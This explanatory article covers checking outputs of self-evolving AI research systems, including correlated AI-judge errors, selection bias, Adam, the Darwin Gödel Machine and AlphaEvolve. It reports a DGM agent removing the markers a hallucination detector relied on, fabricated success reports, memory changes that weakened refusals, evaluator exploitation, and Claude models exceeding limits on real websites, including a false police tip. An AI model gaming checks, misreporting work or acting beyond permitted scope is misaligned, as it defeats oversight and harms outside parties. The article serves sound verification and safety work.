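# Verifying the outputs of self-evolving AI systems: how to check automatically generated hypotheses and experiments before acting on them

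## How self-evolving research systems work and what can be checked

A self-evolving AI system generates candidates, tests them, and uses the results to change its later candidates, its memory or its own code. In research, the candidates are hypotheses, experiments, algorithms or whole papers, and most current systems use large language models (LLMs) to write them. Verifying an output means checking whether it is right without relying on the system's own report, before anyone publishes it, builds on it or spends laboratory time on it.

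*AI for Science*, a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, states that AI systems now produce scientific outputs at a scale that "increasingly exceeds human capacity for manual review". In *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery*, Cory-Wright adds that laboratory experiments, clinical trials and peer review do not speed up just because ideas arrive faster, and that no single method of verification works in every field.

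### The loop and what comes out of it

Each round of the loop starts with the system writing a candidate, usually with earlier results and scores in the model's prompt. The system then turns the candidate into code or instructions for laboratory equipment and runs it. Code often runs in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep an experiment's effects away from the outside world. Next, an evaluator scores the outcome, and its score determines which candidates the system keeps. The evaluator can be a program, a model, a person or an instrument. The system stores the candidates it keeps as material for later proposals, and it may also edit its own prompts, tools, code or model parameters before the next round. Throughout the process, the software should write an execution log, which records what ran and what the results were.

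*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this loop for systems that write software. At round t the agent is a triple, Aₜ = (Sₜ, Hₜ, θₜ), where S is its stored assets (memory, skills, tools and context), H is the architecture around the model and θ is the model's parameters. Running the agent on a task produces software zₜ, a record of the agent's actions τₜ and feedback fₜ. An update rule U then proposes a new agent, Ãₜ₊₁ = U(Aₜ, τₜ, fₜ). If the proposal passes, Aₜ₊₁ = Ãₜ₊₁; otherwise the system keeps the old agent, so Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ.

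The software z and the agent A are different objects, so testing one does not test the other. Passing its tests is evidence that a repaired program works under the conditions those tests cover. Zhou and colleagues want improvement in the agent to be shown by comparing the updated agent with a frozen copy of the old one. The comparison needs held-out tests, which use cases that played no part in producing or selecting the candidate, and matched conditions, so that gains from extra attempts or computing are not mistaken for learning. By their criteria, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, only solves tasks, because it improves programs but not itself. It meets the wider definition above because its results shape its later candidates.

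In research, a checker may face a hypothesis, an experimental result or a change to the system, and each can go wrong in a different way. A hypothesis is a claim about the world, and it can be false even if every experiment ran as planned. An experimental result is a narrower claim that a particular procedure, run on particular data, produced a particular number. It is wrong if a different procedure produced the number or if no procedure was run. A change to the system can help or harm, rather than be true or false, and its effects continue in every later round, including on tasks that no test covered.

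Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured harm of this kind. They ran SE-Agent, a coding agent that draws strategies from its past attempts, on a standard set of software repairs for three rounds. The model's parameters stayed fixed and only the memory grew. Beforehand, the agent refused 99.4% of harmful instructions in a separate safety test. With the new memory in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A test of software repair alone could not have detected this decline in safety.

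Results like this explain why *Self-Evolving Coding Agents: From Digital Programs to Physical-World Intelligence* (2026), which has nearly the same title as Zhou and colleagues' survey, sets many conditions for accepting a change. The change must raise the score on a fixed held-out suite, cause no regression on protected suites, fit the existing interfaces and allow engineers to roll it back. It must also have valid provenance, meaning that a reported number can be traced to the run that produced it.

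Even a gate like that usually operates only once. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lesson that held under one set of conditions can stay in memory and mislead under another, and that no current memory store separates a validated lesson from one that worked by luck. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) addresses this problem by measuring agents at six checkpoints to see whether what they learned survives later updates and adapts when old rules go out of date.

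### Five questions

Suppose a system reports that a new training recipe raised an image classifier's accuracy from 90% to 92%. A checker can ask at least five questions about this result, and a good answer to one does not answer the others.

An integrity check compares the report with the execution log to see whether the work happened as described. It does not assess the work's scientific worth. The check is needed because a language model can write a plausible number that no run produced. Ding and colleagues cite an audit called EviBound, in which a research agent reported success on all eight of its tasks, but verification confirmed none of them.

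Two different procedures test whether a result recurs, and people use overlapping names for them. Re-execution means running the same code on the same data to see whether the reported result appears. Independent replication means that someone other than the producer tests the same claim with a new implementation, new data or a new measurement. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) makes nearly the same distinction. It uses "reproducibility" for consistent results from the original data and code, and "replicability" for consistent results from studies that each collected their own data. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* adds "robustness" for a different analysis of the same data.

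Re-running the code exposes invented numbers and missing files, but not mistakes in the code, because the second run repeats them. If the training set contained copies of the test images, a second run would also give 92%.

Replication is a much harder test to pass. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a study in Nature, retested 274 positive claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018. It found a statistically significant effect in the original direction for 151 of them (55.1%), although its tests were large enough to detect the original effects almost every time. Other definitions of success gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The study's summary explains that some of the shortfall was expected because only positive results were retested. Scores selected for being high tend to be lower when measured again, and a system that keeps its best-scoring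 candidates makes the same kind of selection in every round.

The 92% may be correctly reported and repeatable but still not support the claim that the recipe helped. The system may also have trained the new classifier for longer, or accuracy on this data may vary by two points from one random start to the next. A fair baseline accounts for the longer training. Checking for random variation requires a null model, a deliberately uninformative alternative that shows how often a pattern would appear by chance.

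Whether a claim is new can be checked against the existing literature, but novelty has little to do with whether the claim is true. Ding and colleagues describe two studies by Si and coauthors. In the first, expert reviewers rated an LLM's research ideas as more novel than ideas from human experts. In the follow-up, researchers carried out the ideas, and the novelty ratings poorly predicted how the ideas turned out.

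Whether a result is safe to act on depends as much on the action as on the evidence. Trying the recipe on a spare machine takes few resources and is easy to undo, so 50% confidence may be enough. Giving patients a drug or letting a system overwrite its own code requires stronger evidence, because mistakes can be more harmful and harder to undo. Even a true, well-supported finding can be dangerous to use or publish, for example if it helps someone make a toxin.

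### Why the system's own approval is weak evidence

Many systems answer some of these questions themselves using an AI judge, a language model that grades or reviews another system's output. The judge often comes from the same family as the model that did the work, and then it tends to miss the same errors. According to Ding and colleagues, one mechanism is that judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, which is also the kind of text language models are trained to produce. What the judge rewards and what the generator is trained to produce can therefore converge, whether or not the work is correct.

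Using another company's model as the judge helps less than one would hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The errors of more accurate models coincided more often, even when the models had different makers and designs. When Kim and colleagues used some of the models to grade others, each grader overrated models weaker than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between LLM judges and a different, cheaper kind of automatic grader.

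Selection makes these problems worse. Every evaluator overrates some bad candidates, and a system that keeps the top scorers from a large batch will tend to collect them, even without any intent to cheat. Raising the evaluator's score without achieving what it was meant to measure is called objective hacking. Real cases have occurred with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself.

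If a test wrongly passes 5% of false hypotheses, and a system tries 20 independent variants of the analysis and reports the best one, a false hypothesis gets through with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Someone who sees only the reported run cannot distinguish it from a pass on a single attempt. When the evaluator is the system's own reviewer model, the generator also learns over repeated rounds to produce what that model scores highly, such as confident phrasing or a familiar layout.

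### What a passed test is worth

Even a single, honestly run test is weaker evidence than it seems when most hypotheses are false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and the test has 80% power, meaning that it passes 80% of the true ones, and a 5% false-positive rate. On average, it passes 40 true hypotheses (0.80 × 50) and 47.5 false ones (0.05 × 950), so about 46% of the hypotheses that pass are true. The table shows how various second tests change that figure.

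| Stage | True hypotheses left | False hypotheses left | Share true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any test | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| After the first test | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| Then re-execution of the same code on the same data | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| Then a second, independent test with the same rates | 32 | 2.4 | 93% |
| Then a second test that passes half of the false ones again | 32 | 23.75 | 57% |

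The odds that a hypothesis is true start at 1 to 19. Passing an independent test multiplies those odds by 0.80/0.05, or 16, and passing a second multiplies them by 16 again. If shared blind spots let through half of the false hypotheses that passed the first test, the second test multiplies the odds by only 0.80/0.50, or 1.6. Exact re-execution leaves the odds unchanged, assuming the first run was genuine, because everything that passed before passes again. Two rounds of testing also reject 18 of the 50 true hypotheses.

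Two common measures of a checker, recall and precision, can hide the problem. Recall is the share of real errors that the checker finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real errors. As an error detector, the first test has 95% recall, because it rejects 902.5 of the 950 false hypotheses. It also rejects 10 true ones, so its precision is 99%. Despite these high scores, a hypothesis that passes the test is more likely to be false than true.

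*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how strongly AI judges' errors are correlated when they pick the better of two responses. Its main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompt styles each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. The standard formula for a panel's effective size is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. By this formula, the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

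Stronger judges were more accurate, but their errors were less independent. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, one judge repeats about 60% of another's mistakes (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92). So the 57% row in the table, which assumes that half of the false hypotheses pass twice, is not especially pessimistic. The comparison is loose, though, because picking the better response is a different task from judging a scientific claim.

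The leading models shared few errors with the small open ones, so adding five small models to a panel of six leading models raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. But effective size describes statistical uncertainty and does not predict how often the majority is right. The three leading models alone still had the most accurate majority vote, at 93.3% against 91.5% for the mixed panel.

### What outsiders can inspect

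An outsider who distrusts a system's own approval needs material to check. In their August 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues counted what builders of research agents make available. They searched for work published from 2023 to June 2026, added a few older or related systems by hand, and had 125 candidates after removing duplicates. Of these, 35 met their definition of an autonomous research agent. They read 26 in full and coded each for its level of autonomy, released materials, method of checking novelty and four other features. Twenty-four of the 26 are runnable systems.

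Of those 24, 83% release their code and 71% their prompts. Only 38% release the random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) or the execution traces (logs of the runs). This gap matters most for rerunning the experiments, because with code alone, a second run may give a different number, and nobody can tell whether the first came from luck, a different setting or fabrication. Two-thirds disclose how they selected the result they report. Some method of checking novelty appears in 38%, but Ding and colleagues found no independent evidence that any system's novelty check works.

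They also looked for closed loops, in which results feed back into the next step, and found nine. They count a loop as externally validated only if something outside the system, such as a physical measurement or an independent checker, decides whether a result changes the next hypothesis. In seven of the nine, an internal score, a benchmark or an automated reviewer makes that decision. The released material for the eighth does not demonstrate the claimed loop. Only CAMEO qualifies, a materials-discovery platform from 2020 that predates LLM agents and uses physical measurements to choose its next experiment. So no LLM-based system in the sample qualifies. ChatBattery comes close, but its laboratory tests only confirmed a final candidate and did not guide the search.

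Ding and colleagues are cautious about these figures. A single coder did the main reading. A second coder redid ten systems on the four most subjective features and agreed on 90% of the labels for released materials, 60% for novelty checks, 60% for the disclosure of selection and 50% for the level of autonomy. The second coder read only abstracts, which rarely mention seeds or traces, so the comparison shows how repeatable the labels are but cannot confirm the full-text reading. Nobody tested whether the released code runs. A few wrong labels would not erase the difference between 83% and 38%. The count of nine closed loops is less certain because it depends on the level of autonomy, the feature with the lowest agreement, and comes from a small sample centred on machine-learning research.

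### Adam

Automated research systems can record nearly everything they do, as Adam did, a "Robot Scientist" that went into service at Aberystwyth University at the end of 2005. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how it worked. Adam had a logical model of yeast metabolism, with gaps where biologists knew that an enzyme existed but not which gene encodes it. It looked up genes for the same enzyme in other organisms, found the most similar genes in yeast, and proposed those as candidates. Each hypothesis was a line of logic such as encodesORFtoEC('YBR166C', '1.1.1.25'), which pairs a gene with an enzyme class. Adam then grew yeast strains that lacked the gene, with and without added nutrients, next to normal yeast as a control. Its software analysed the growth curves statistically.

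Because software made every decision, the work was recorded as it was done. *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* (King, Liakata and colleagues, 2011) describes a record of 9,312 research units arranged in a tree ten levels deep. One path runs from the whole investigation to the study of one enzyme, then to one gene, one added compound (lysine) and one replicate with more than 300 observations. A reader can use a program to query the tree and check, for instance, that two strains grew under the same conditions. *Representation of research hypotheses* shows how to express the hypotheses in logical form, including ways to break a general hypothesis into specific ones that an experiment can test.

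There is little doubt that Adam's work happened as reported, but checking whether its conclusions were true and new took more effort. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12. Its makers verified three of those conclusions with conventional experiments by hand, so the measurements were new but not made by outsiders. A closer search of the literature found supporting evidence for six more, which makes those six more likely to be true but somewhat less likely to be entirely new.

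One of the 20 conclusions was wrong despite the complete record. Adam predicted that the gene YIL033C encodes the enzyme glutaminase, and growth tests with 11 compounds supported the prediction. But the gene encodes part of a protein kinase that regulates metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern. Adam's model of yeast contained no kinases, so Adam could not propose or test this explanation. Sparkes and colleagues add that the gene may have both functions.

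## The Darwin Gödel Machine: tests in a sandbox

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) runs experiments to find out which rewrites of its own code work, whereas Adam ran them to learn about yeast. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change its code only after proving that the change was beneficial. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes, because whether a new tool helps a coding agent depends on the language model that uses it and on the task. Instead, they test each new version on a set of programming tasks in a sandbox and use its success rate as evidence of whether the change helped.

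### How the system rewrites itself

The DGM keeps an archive of coding agents, which starts with only one. Each agent is Python code around a language model whose parameters never change. The first agent is deliberately simple, with one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and editing files.

In each iteration, the DGM picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of selection rises roughly with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a feature that might have helped. It then receives that proposal as a programming task and edits a copy of its own code to produce the child. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score; otherwise the DGM discards it.

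A low score makes an agent less likely to be chosen as a parent but does not remove it from the archive. This helped in the main experiment, where the best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored below their own parents. The agents cannot change the rules for keeping the archive or choosing parents.

Full benchmarks are expensive, so Zhang and colleagues test in stages. On SWE-bench, a set of repairs to open-source Python projects, every child agent first attempts 10 tasks. Agents that can still edit code then attempt 50 more. Only those that solve over 40% of the 60 and rank in the archive's top two go on to 200 tasks. On Polyglot, which mostly asks for a solution in a single file in one of several programming languages, an agent that solves over 40% of its first 10 tasks goes on to a set of 50.

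### Gains on two benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 iterations on each benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the modifications. The agents themselves ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for SWE-bench and on OpenAI's o3-mini for Polyglot. The features that the system added to itself included viewing a file by line numbers, editing by replacing a string rather than the whole file, and making several attempts at a task before asking another model to choose the best. The table compares the first agent with the best evolved one.

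| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench, tasks used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, using the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
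| SWE-bench, using the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

A system that tries 80 rewrites might improve even if none of them made it better at rewriting. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent wrote every modification. It improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. Another version, which kept no archive and always modified the latest working agent, also did worse than the full DGM because one bad change made every later improvement harder.

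The last two rows of the table are held-out tests, since each agent evolved without access to the other benchmark. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. This is good evidence that the rewrites made the agent better at programming in general. The evidence that improvements from the Polyglot run transfer to SWE-bench is weak, because a difference of 4.5 percentage points on 200 tasks is only about one standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation).

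The agents ran in isolated sandboxes with strict time limits and limited network access, and could not modify the host computer. They could edit only Python code, for the narrow purpose of doing better on coding benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues monitored the changes, and the archive preserved each agent's ancestry and code for later review. They report no harmful or malicious behaviour, but warn that a benchmark that leaves out safety could let problems grow from one generation to the next. The growing memory that Shao and colleagues tested caused this kind of damage.

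### An agent that disabled its detector

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the DGM to reduce hallucination. The language model inside a coding agent sometimes writes text that looks like the output of a tool it never ran, such as a report that all the tests passed. This text stays in the prompt, so the agent may then treat the tests as passed. To detect such fabrication, they used a detector that relied on markers the agent's software placed around genuine tool messages. The DGM favoured agents in which the detector found little fabrication.

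One agent scored highly by removing the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions prohibited this. The detector relied on those markers, so the high score did not show whether the fabrication had stopped. This is a clear case of objective hacking, which happened more often when the agents could see the checking functions.

The detector was outside the agent's control, but the agent could rewrite the code that produced the markers. An execution log has the same weakness if the system under test writes it. Moving the logging into software that the agent cannot edit would close this gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable component that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. Such a component would still have to measure the right thing. Searches in mathematics, for example, have exploited evaluators that they could not edit.

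The archive stores every code change, so a person who reads the changes can see that one of them deletes the detector's evidence. No one could have detected this trick from the score. Reading every change is feasible for 80 agents, but much less feasible for a system that produces thousands.

### The best of many scores

Picking the highest score among many agents can give a misleading result even if no agent exploits a loophole. Suppose 100 agents each attempt 200 tasks, and each has a 50% chance of solving any task. The standard error of one agent's score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring agent is expected to score about 59% (50 + 2.5 × 3.5), although it is no better than the rest. Its expected score on 200 new tasks is 50%.

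Real agents usually attempt the same tasks, and some tasks are easier than others, so their scores are correlated. Let ρ be the correlation between two agents' results on the same task. Variation that the agents share doesn't affect which one is ahead, so the expected lead of the best agent is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

| Equally good agents | Tasks each | Correlation ρ | Expected best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
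| 100 | 200 | 0 | 59% |
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 68% |
| 100 | 200 | 0.5 | 56% |
| 100 | 200 | 0.9 | 53% |
| 10 | 200 | 0 | 55% |

Sharing tasks also adds a new error. If the 200 tasks happen to be easy, every agent scores too high. This error does not affect the ranking, and comparing each agent with the original one on the same tasks largely removes it.

The best agent's remaining lead may come from luck in that run or from habits that happen to suit those tasks. If the agent was lucky, rerunning it on the same tasks will lower the score. If its habits fit the tasks, the rerun will reproduce the high score, and only new tasks will expose the fit. This fit can also build up over time in the DGM, because each parent reads the logs of its attempts before it writes a child. The calculation above does not cover that effect.

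The Polyglot results look like a real case of selection inflating a score. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent, which was not selected for its score, got 14.0% and 14.2%. The measured gain therefore fell from 24 points to 16.5. The full benchmark includes the original 50 tasks, so the drop on unseen tasks alone was probably somewhat larger. Selection is not the only possible explanation, because the best agent's score on 50 tasks has a standard error of more than 6 points. Zhang and colleagues ran the full benchmark to get a more accurate estimate, and their abstract gives the lower figure.

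Selection cannot explain the main SWE-bench result. If all 80 rewrites had been useless and every agent had kept a true success rate of 20%, the best would be expected to score about 27% on 200 independent tasks. The DGM's best agent scored 50%.

### Remedies and their limits

Hiding the checking functions takes little effort, and it made objective hacking rarer in the hallucination experiment. But agents can still evolve to exploit a weakness that none of them has seen. If a random change happens to produce a false pass, the resulting agent gets a high score and more descendants. Each score the system receives also gives it a little information about the hidden check.

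Re-testing a candidate on fresh tasks before promoting it reduces the effect of lucky scores, but it helps less the more often those tasks are reused. If the ten best of the 100 equal agents each attempt 200 new tasks and the system reports the best of those scores, the expected figure is about 55%, so some of the inflation returns. Only a further set of tasks, used once on the final choice, gives an unbiased estimate. Re-testing also does little against objective hacking, because an agent that has disabled a detector will do just as well against that detector on new tasks.

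Another approach is to look at how the agent arrived at its answer. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) applies four checks to scores that a benchmark has already recorded. It reruns the benchmark's grader on the saved output, traces where each answer value came from, compares the agent's claim of success with the regraded outcome, and repeats the task five times. The tracing step labels each value according to whether it appeared in a command's output, came from the inputs, was typed by the agent, or appears nowhere in the record. A correct value that the agent typed without computing it is suspicious, unless the task allowed a direct answer. If the evidence is unclear, an AI judge votes three times, and the run fails the check only if at least two votes go against it.

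Sediqin and colleagues tested five agent configurations on 108 long professional tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. Of 84 recorded passes, only 19 (22.6%) cleared all four checks. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 42.2% of 180 passes cleared them. The other passes were not necessarily fraudulent, because a pass also fails if the grader cannot run offline or if the five repeats fall into different score bands. Unstable results were the main cause of failure on Terminal-Bench. Still, every model had some passes with no traceable computation behind them.

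Sediqin and colleagues acknowledge that tracing can miss a made-up number if the agent has a script print it, because the number then looks computed. The method is also harder to apply to research. It uses a reference answer, which the agent never saw, to choose which values to trace, and a new hypothesis has no reference answer. A checker could still trace the numbers in a report, but would need another way to decide which ones matter. Tracing also requires a truthful record of the run, which the DGM agent removed.

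All of these remedies depend on having a suitable evaluator from the start. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents. The system divides the search into periods. During each period, one frozen evaluator grades all the agents that depend on it, while modified evaluators compete on a fixed set of cases with known answers, such as human grades for mathematical proofs or past decisions to accept or reject a paper. At the end of the period, a modified evaluator replaces the frozen one only if it does better on those cases. The system then erases all the scores that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from different evaluators are not comparable.

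The fixed set limits the harm a new evaluator can do. If the system's estimate of each evaluator's accuracy on the set is within η of the true value, the new evaluator can be at most 2η less accurate on the set than the old one. If η is 3 percentage points, the limit is 6 points.

The system ranks candidates by a cautious estimate of their success rate instead of the raw rate. For an agent with S successes and F failures, it takes the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which describes the plausible values of the true rate. An agent with 9 successes in 10 attempts gets about 0.64, and one with 80 in 100 gets about 0.73, so the second ranks higher because its longer record is less likely to be luck. The correction treats each agent separately, though, and does not account for how many agents are compared. In the example of 100 equal agents, the best one's 118 successes in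 200 would give a cautious estimate of about 53%, still above the true rate of 50%.

Iacob and colleagues avoid this problem in their final results by splitting the data into three parts. The agent that writes the modifications sees results from the first part, selection uses the second, and the third is not used until the search ends. On the third part of DeepSWE, a software benchmark, the evolved coder solved 82.1% of tasks, against 75.0% for a similar search with a fixed evaluator. The scores reported for the evolved coders are all multiples of 1/28, so the test set may have 28 tasks, in which case the lead is only two tasks. On Polyglot the lead was smaller, at 71.7% against 69.9%.

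Evidence is weaker for the outputs closest to research. Tests can show whether a program works, but the system has no ground truth for the papers it writes, only past acceptance decisions for checking its reviewer. A panel of AI judges accepted 40.5% of the papers from the evolved writers, up from 21.8%. This shows that the papers became more acceptable to such judges, not that more of their claims are true. Iacob and colleagues also found that reviewers were too lenient towards machine-written papers, and corrected this by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The correction made reviewers equally strict with human and machine work, but it rewards rejection whether or not the rejection was justified.

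### Effects outside the sandbox

A test can produce a sound score even if the sandbox fails to contain the experiment. The harm then happens during the test, before anyone decides whether to accept the result, so a better evaluator would not prevent it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several such cases, which involved Claude models in tests and everyday internal work. These models do not rewrite themselves, but a self-evolving system runs experiments in much the same way, with less supervision of each one. The models took unapproved actions on real websites and servers, including obtaining restricted data and submitting a sensitive form. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact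 as minimal.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a test that directed Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved killing, and on 18 July the model used a police tip form to submit an invented account of having seen someone near the scene. Its instructions ruled out logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but not forms in general. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

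Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ). The police called the delay unacceptable. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company found the tip in its own test logs, so the evidence had existed all along. A complete log lets people reconstruct what happened, but it protects outsiders only if a person or program reads it in time.

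Reading logs on this scale is error-prone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four more serious cases, in which models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. An AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and the fourth case, from January 2026, came to light only in August, while staff were collecting material for the outside evaluator METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude, which found the same four cases and no others as severe.

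In those four cases the sandbox had internet access by mistake. The UK AI Security Institute allowed access on purpose, as was then its standard practice, when it tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in such tests. Checking the configuration would have caught the accidental connection but not this problem, because the institute had intended to allow access. A sandbox with internet access needs limits on what a model may do with it, and a way to enforce them during the test.

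Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also reviewed transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found no model that had broken out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources, though models had used several misconfigurations inside it.

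Bot Mutiny reports that, after the October cases, Anthropic built further tools and tested them on the cases it had described, and that the tools blocked every one. This is a useful minimum but not a held-out test, because the company already knew those cases when it built the tools. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also taken some public evaluations offline and stopped running others.

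## AlphaEvolve and AI-written proofs: results a program can check

The DGM estimates an agent's ability from a sample of tasks, but for some problems a program can check the answer directly. For example, AlphaEvolve placed 14 points in a region of area 1 so that every triangle they form has an area of at least 0.0278. A short program can confirm this by measuring all 364 triangles, whatever method produced the points.

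### How AlphaEvolve searches

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a system for problems that a person can write as code. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function called `evaluate` that scores each candidate with one or more numbers. Higher numbers are better.

In each round, AlphaEvolve takes earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt with their scores. A language model then generates edits, each consisting of a passage of old code and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and, like the DGM, tests the new program in stages, from small, easy cases to harder ones. A full evaluation can take around 100 compute-hours. AlphaEvolve uses high-scoring programs in later prompts, but the database also keeps a variety of programs so that the search does not settle on one approach too early.

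In mathematics, the evolving programs are usually search procedures. Each one receives the best construction found so far and a fixed amount of time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. These procedures can be hard to understand, but checking the construction doesn't require understanding them.

The best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record was 49, from a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. A numerical search tends to produce coefficients like 0.4999998, which give only an approximate product. The evaluator rounds each coefficient to the nearest whole or half number before testing the method, so a method that passes gives the exact product.

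### A scheduling rule in use

Google's data centres use a scheduler called Borg to assign jobs to machines. A machine with no free memory cannot take another job, even if half its processors are idle. Novikov and colleagues used an early version of AlphaEvolve to find a rule that wastes less of this capacity. For a given job and machine, let c be the fraction of the machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and m the fraction of its free memory. The evolved rule gives the machine this score:

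−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg favours the machine with the highest score. The sum m/c + c/m is smallest when c = m, so this part of the score favours machines where the job would use the same fraction of the free processors and free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free scores −3, because c and m are both 0.5. A machine with 4 processors and 80 GB free scores −5.8. Putting the job there would leave only 2 processors to use the remaining 72 GB of memory.

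The first safeguard was that the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. A bad rule could waste capacity, but it could not send a job to a machine without enough memory. During the search, a simulator scored each candidate on past workloads from Google's data centres. Novikov and colleagues then tested the rule on recent workloads held out from the search, which guards against the selection bias seen in the DGM's scores. The new rule beat the existing one, and Google deployed it everywhere.

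A simulator can be wrong in ways that no simulated test exposes, so the measurement after deployment matters most. That measurement agreed with the simulator, showing that the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in May that the rule had been in use for more than a year. Google made the measurement itself and published the figure without a margin of error, but it had good reason to get it right, since a mistake would affect its own data centres.

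The stages differed for other uses. When AlphaEvolve rewrote low-level code for attention, a core calculation in language models, the evaluator compared the new code with the original on random inputs. These tests can miss rare errors, so human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. That version ran 32% faster than the original.

### Loose scoring

AlphaEvolve can exploit a flaw in an evaluator without editing it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happened when the researchers tried the system on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 of the problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight.

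The first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried concerns the overlap between a function and a shifted copy of itself. The evaluator estimated the overlap by numerical integration, which computes a function at a limited number of points and estimates the integral from those values. AlphaEvolve always eventually proposed a highly irregular function that exploited this approximation and got an impossibly high score. Georgiev and colleagues would now allow only step functions with steps of equal width, which worked well on similar problems. For these functions, the overlap changes linearly as the shift moves between consecutive multiples of the step width, so a program can find the exact minimum by checking a finite number of shifts.

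Another evaluator had a geometric error that more precise arithmetic would not have fixed. The problem was to find the lowest possible density of triangles in a network for each density of connections. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks, and the evaluator plotted them as points, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath. But a straight line between two achievable points can include combinations of densities that no network has. AlphaEvolve spaced its points to exploit this and got a smaller area than the true optimum allows. Georgiev and colleagues replaced the straight lines with bounds that hold for every network, and the search then converged on the right answer. They had noticed the error because mathematicians already knew the optimal curve, but on an open problem the same score could have been mistaken for a discovery.

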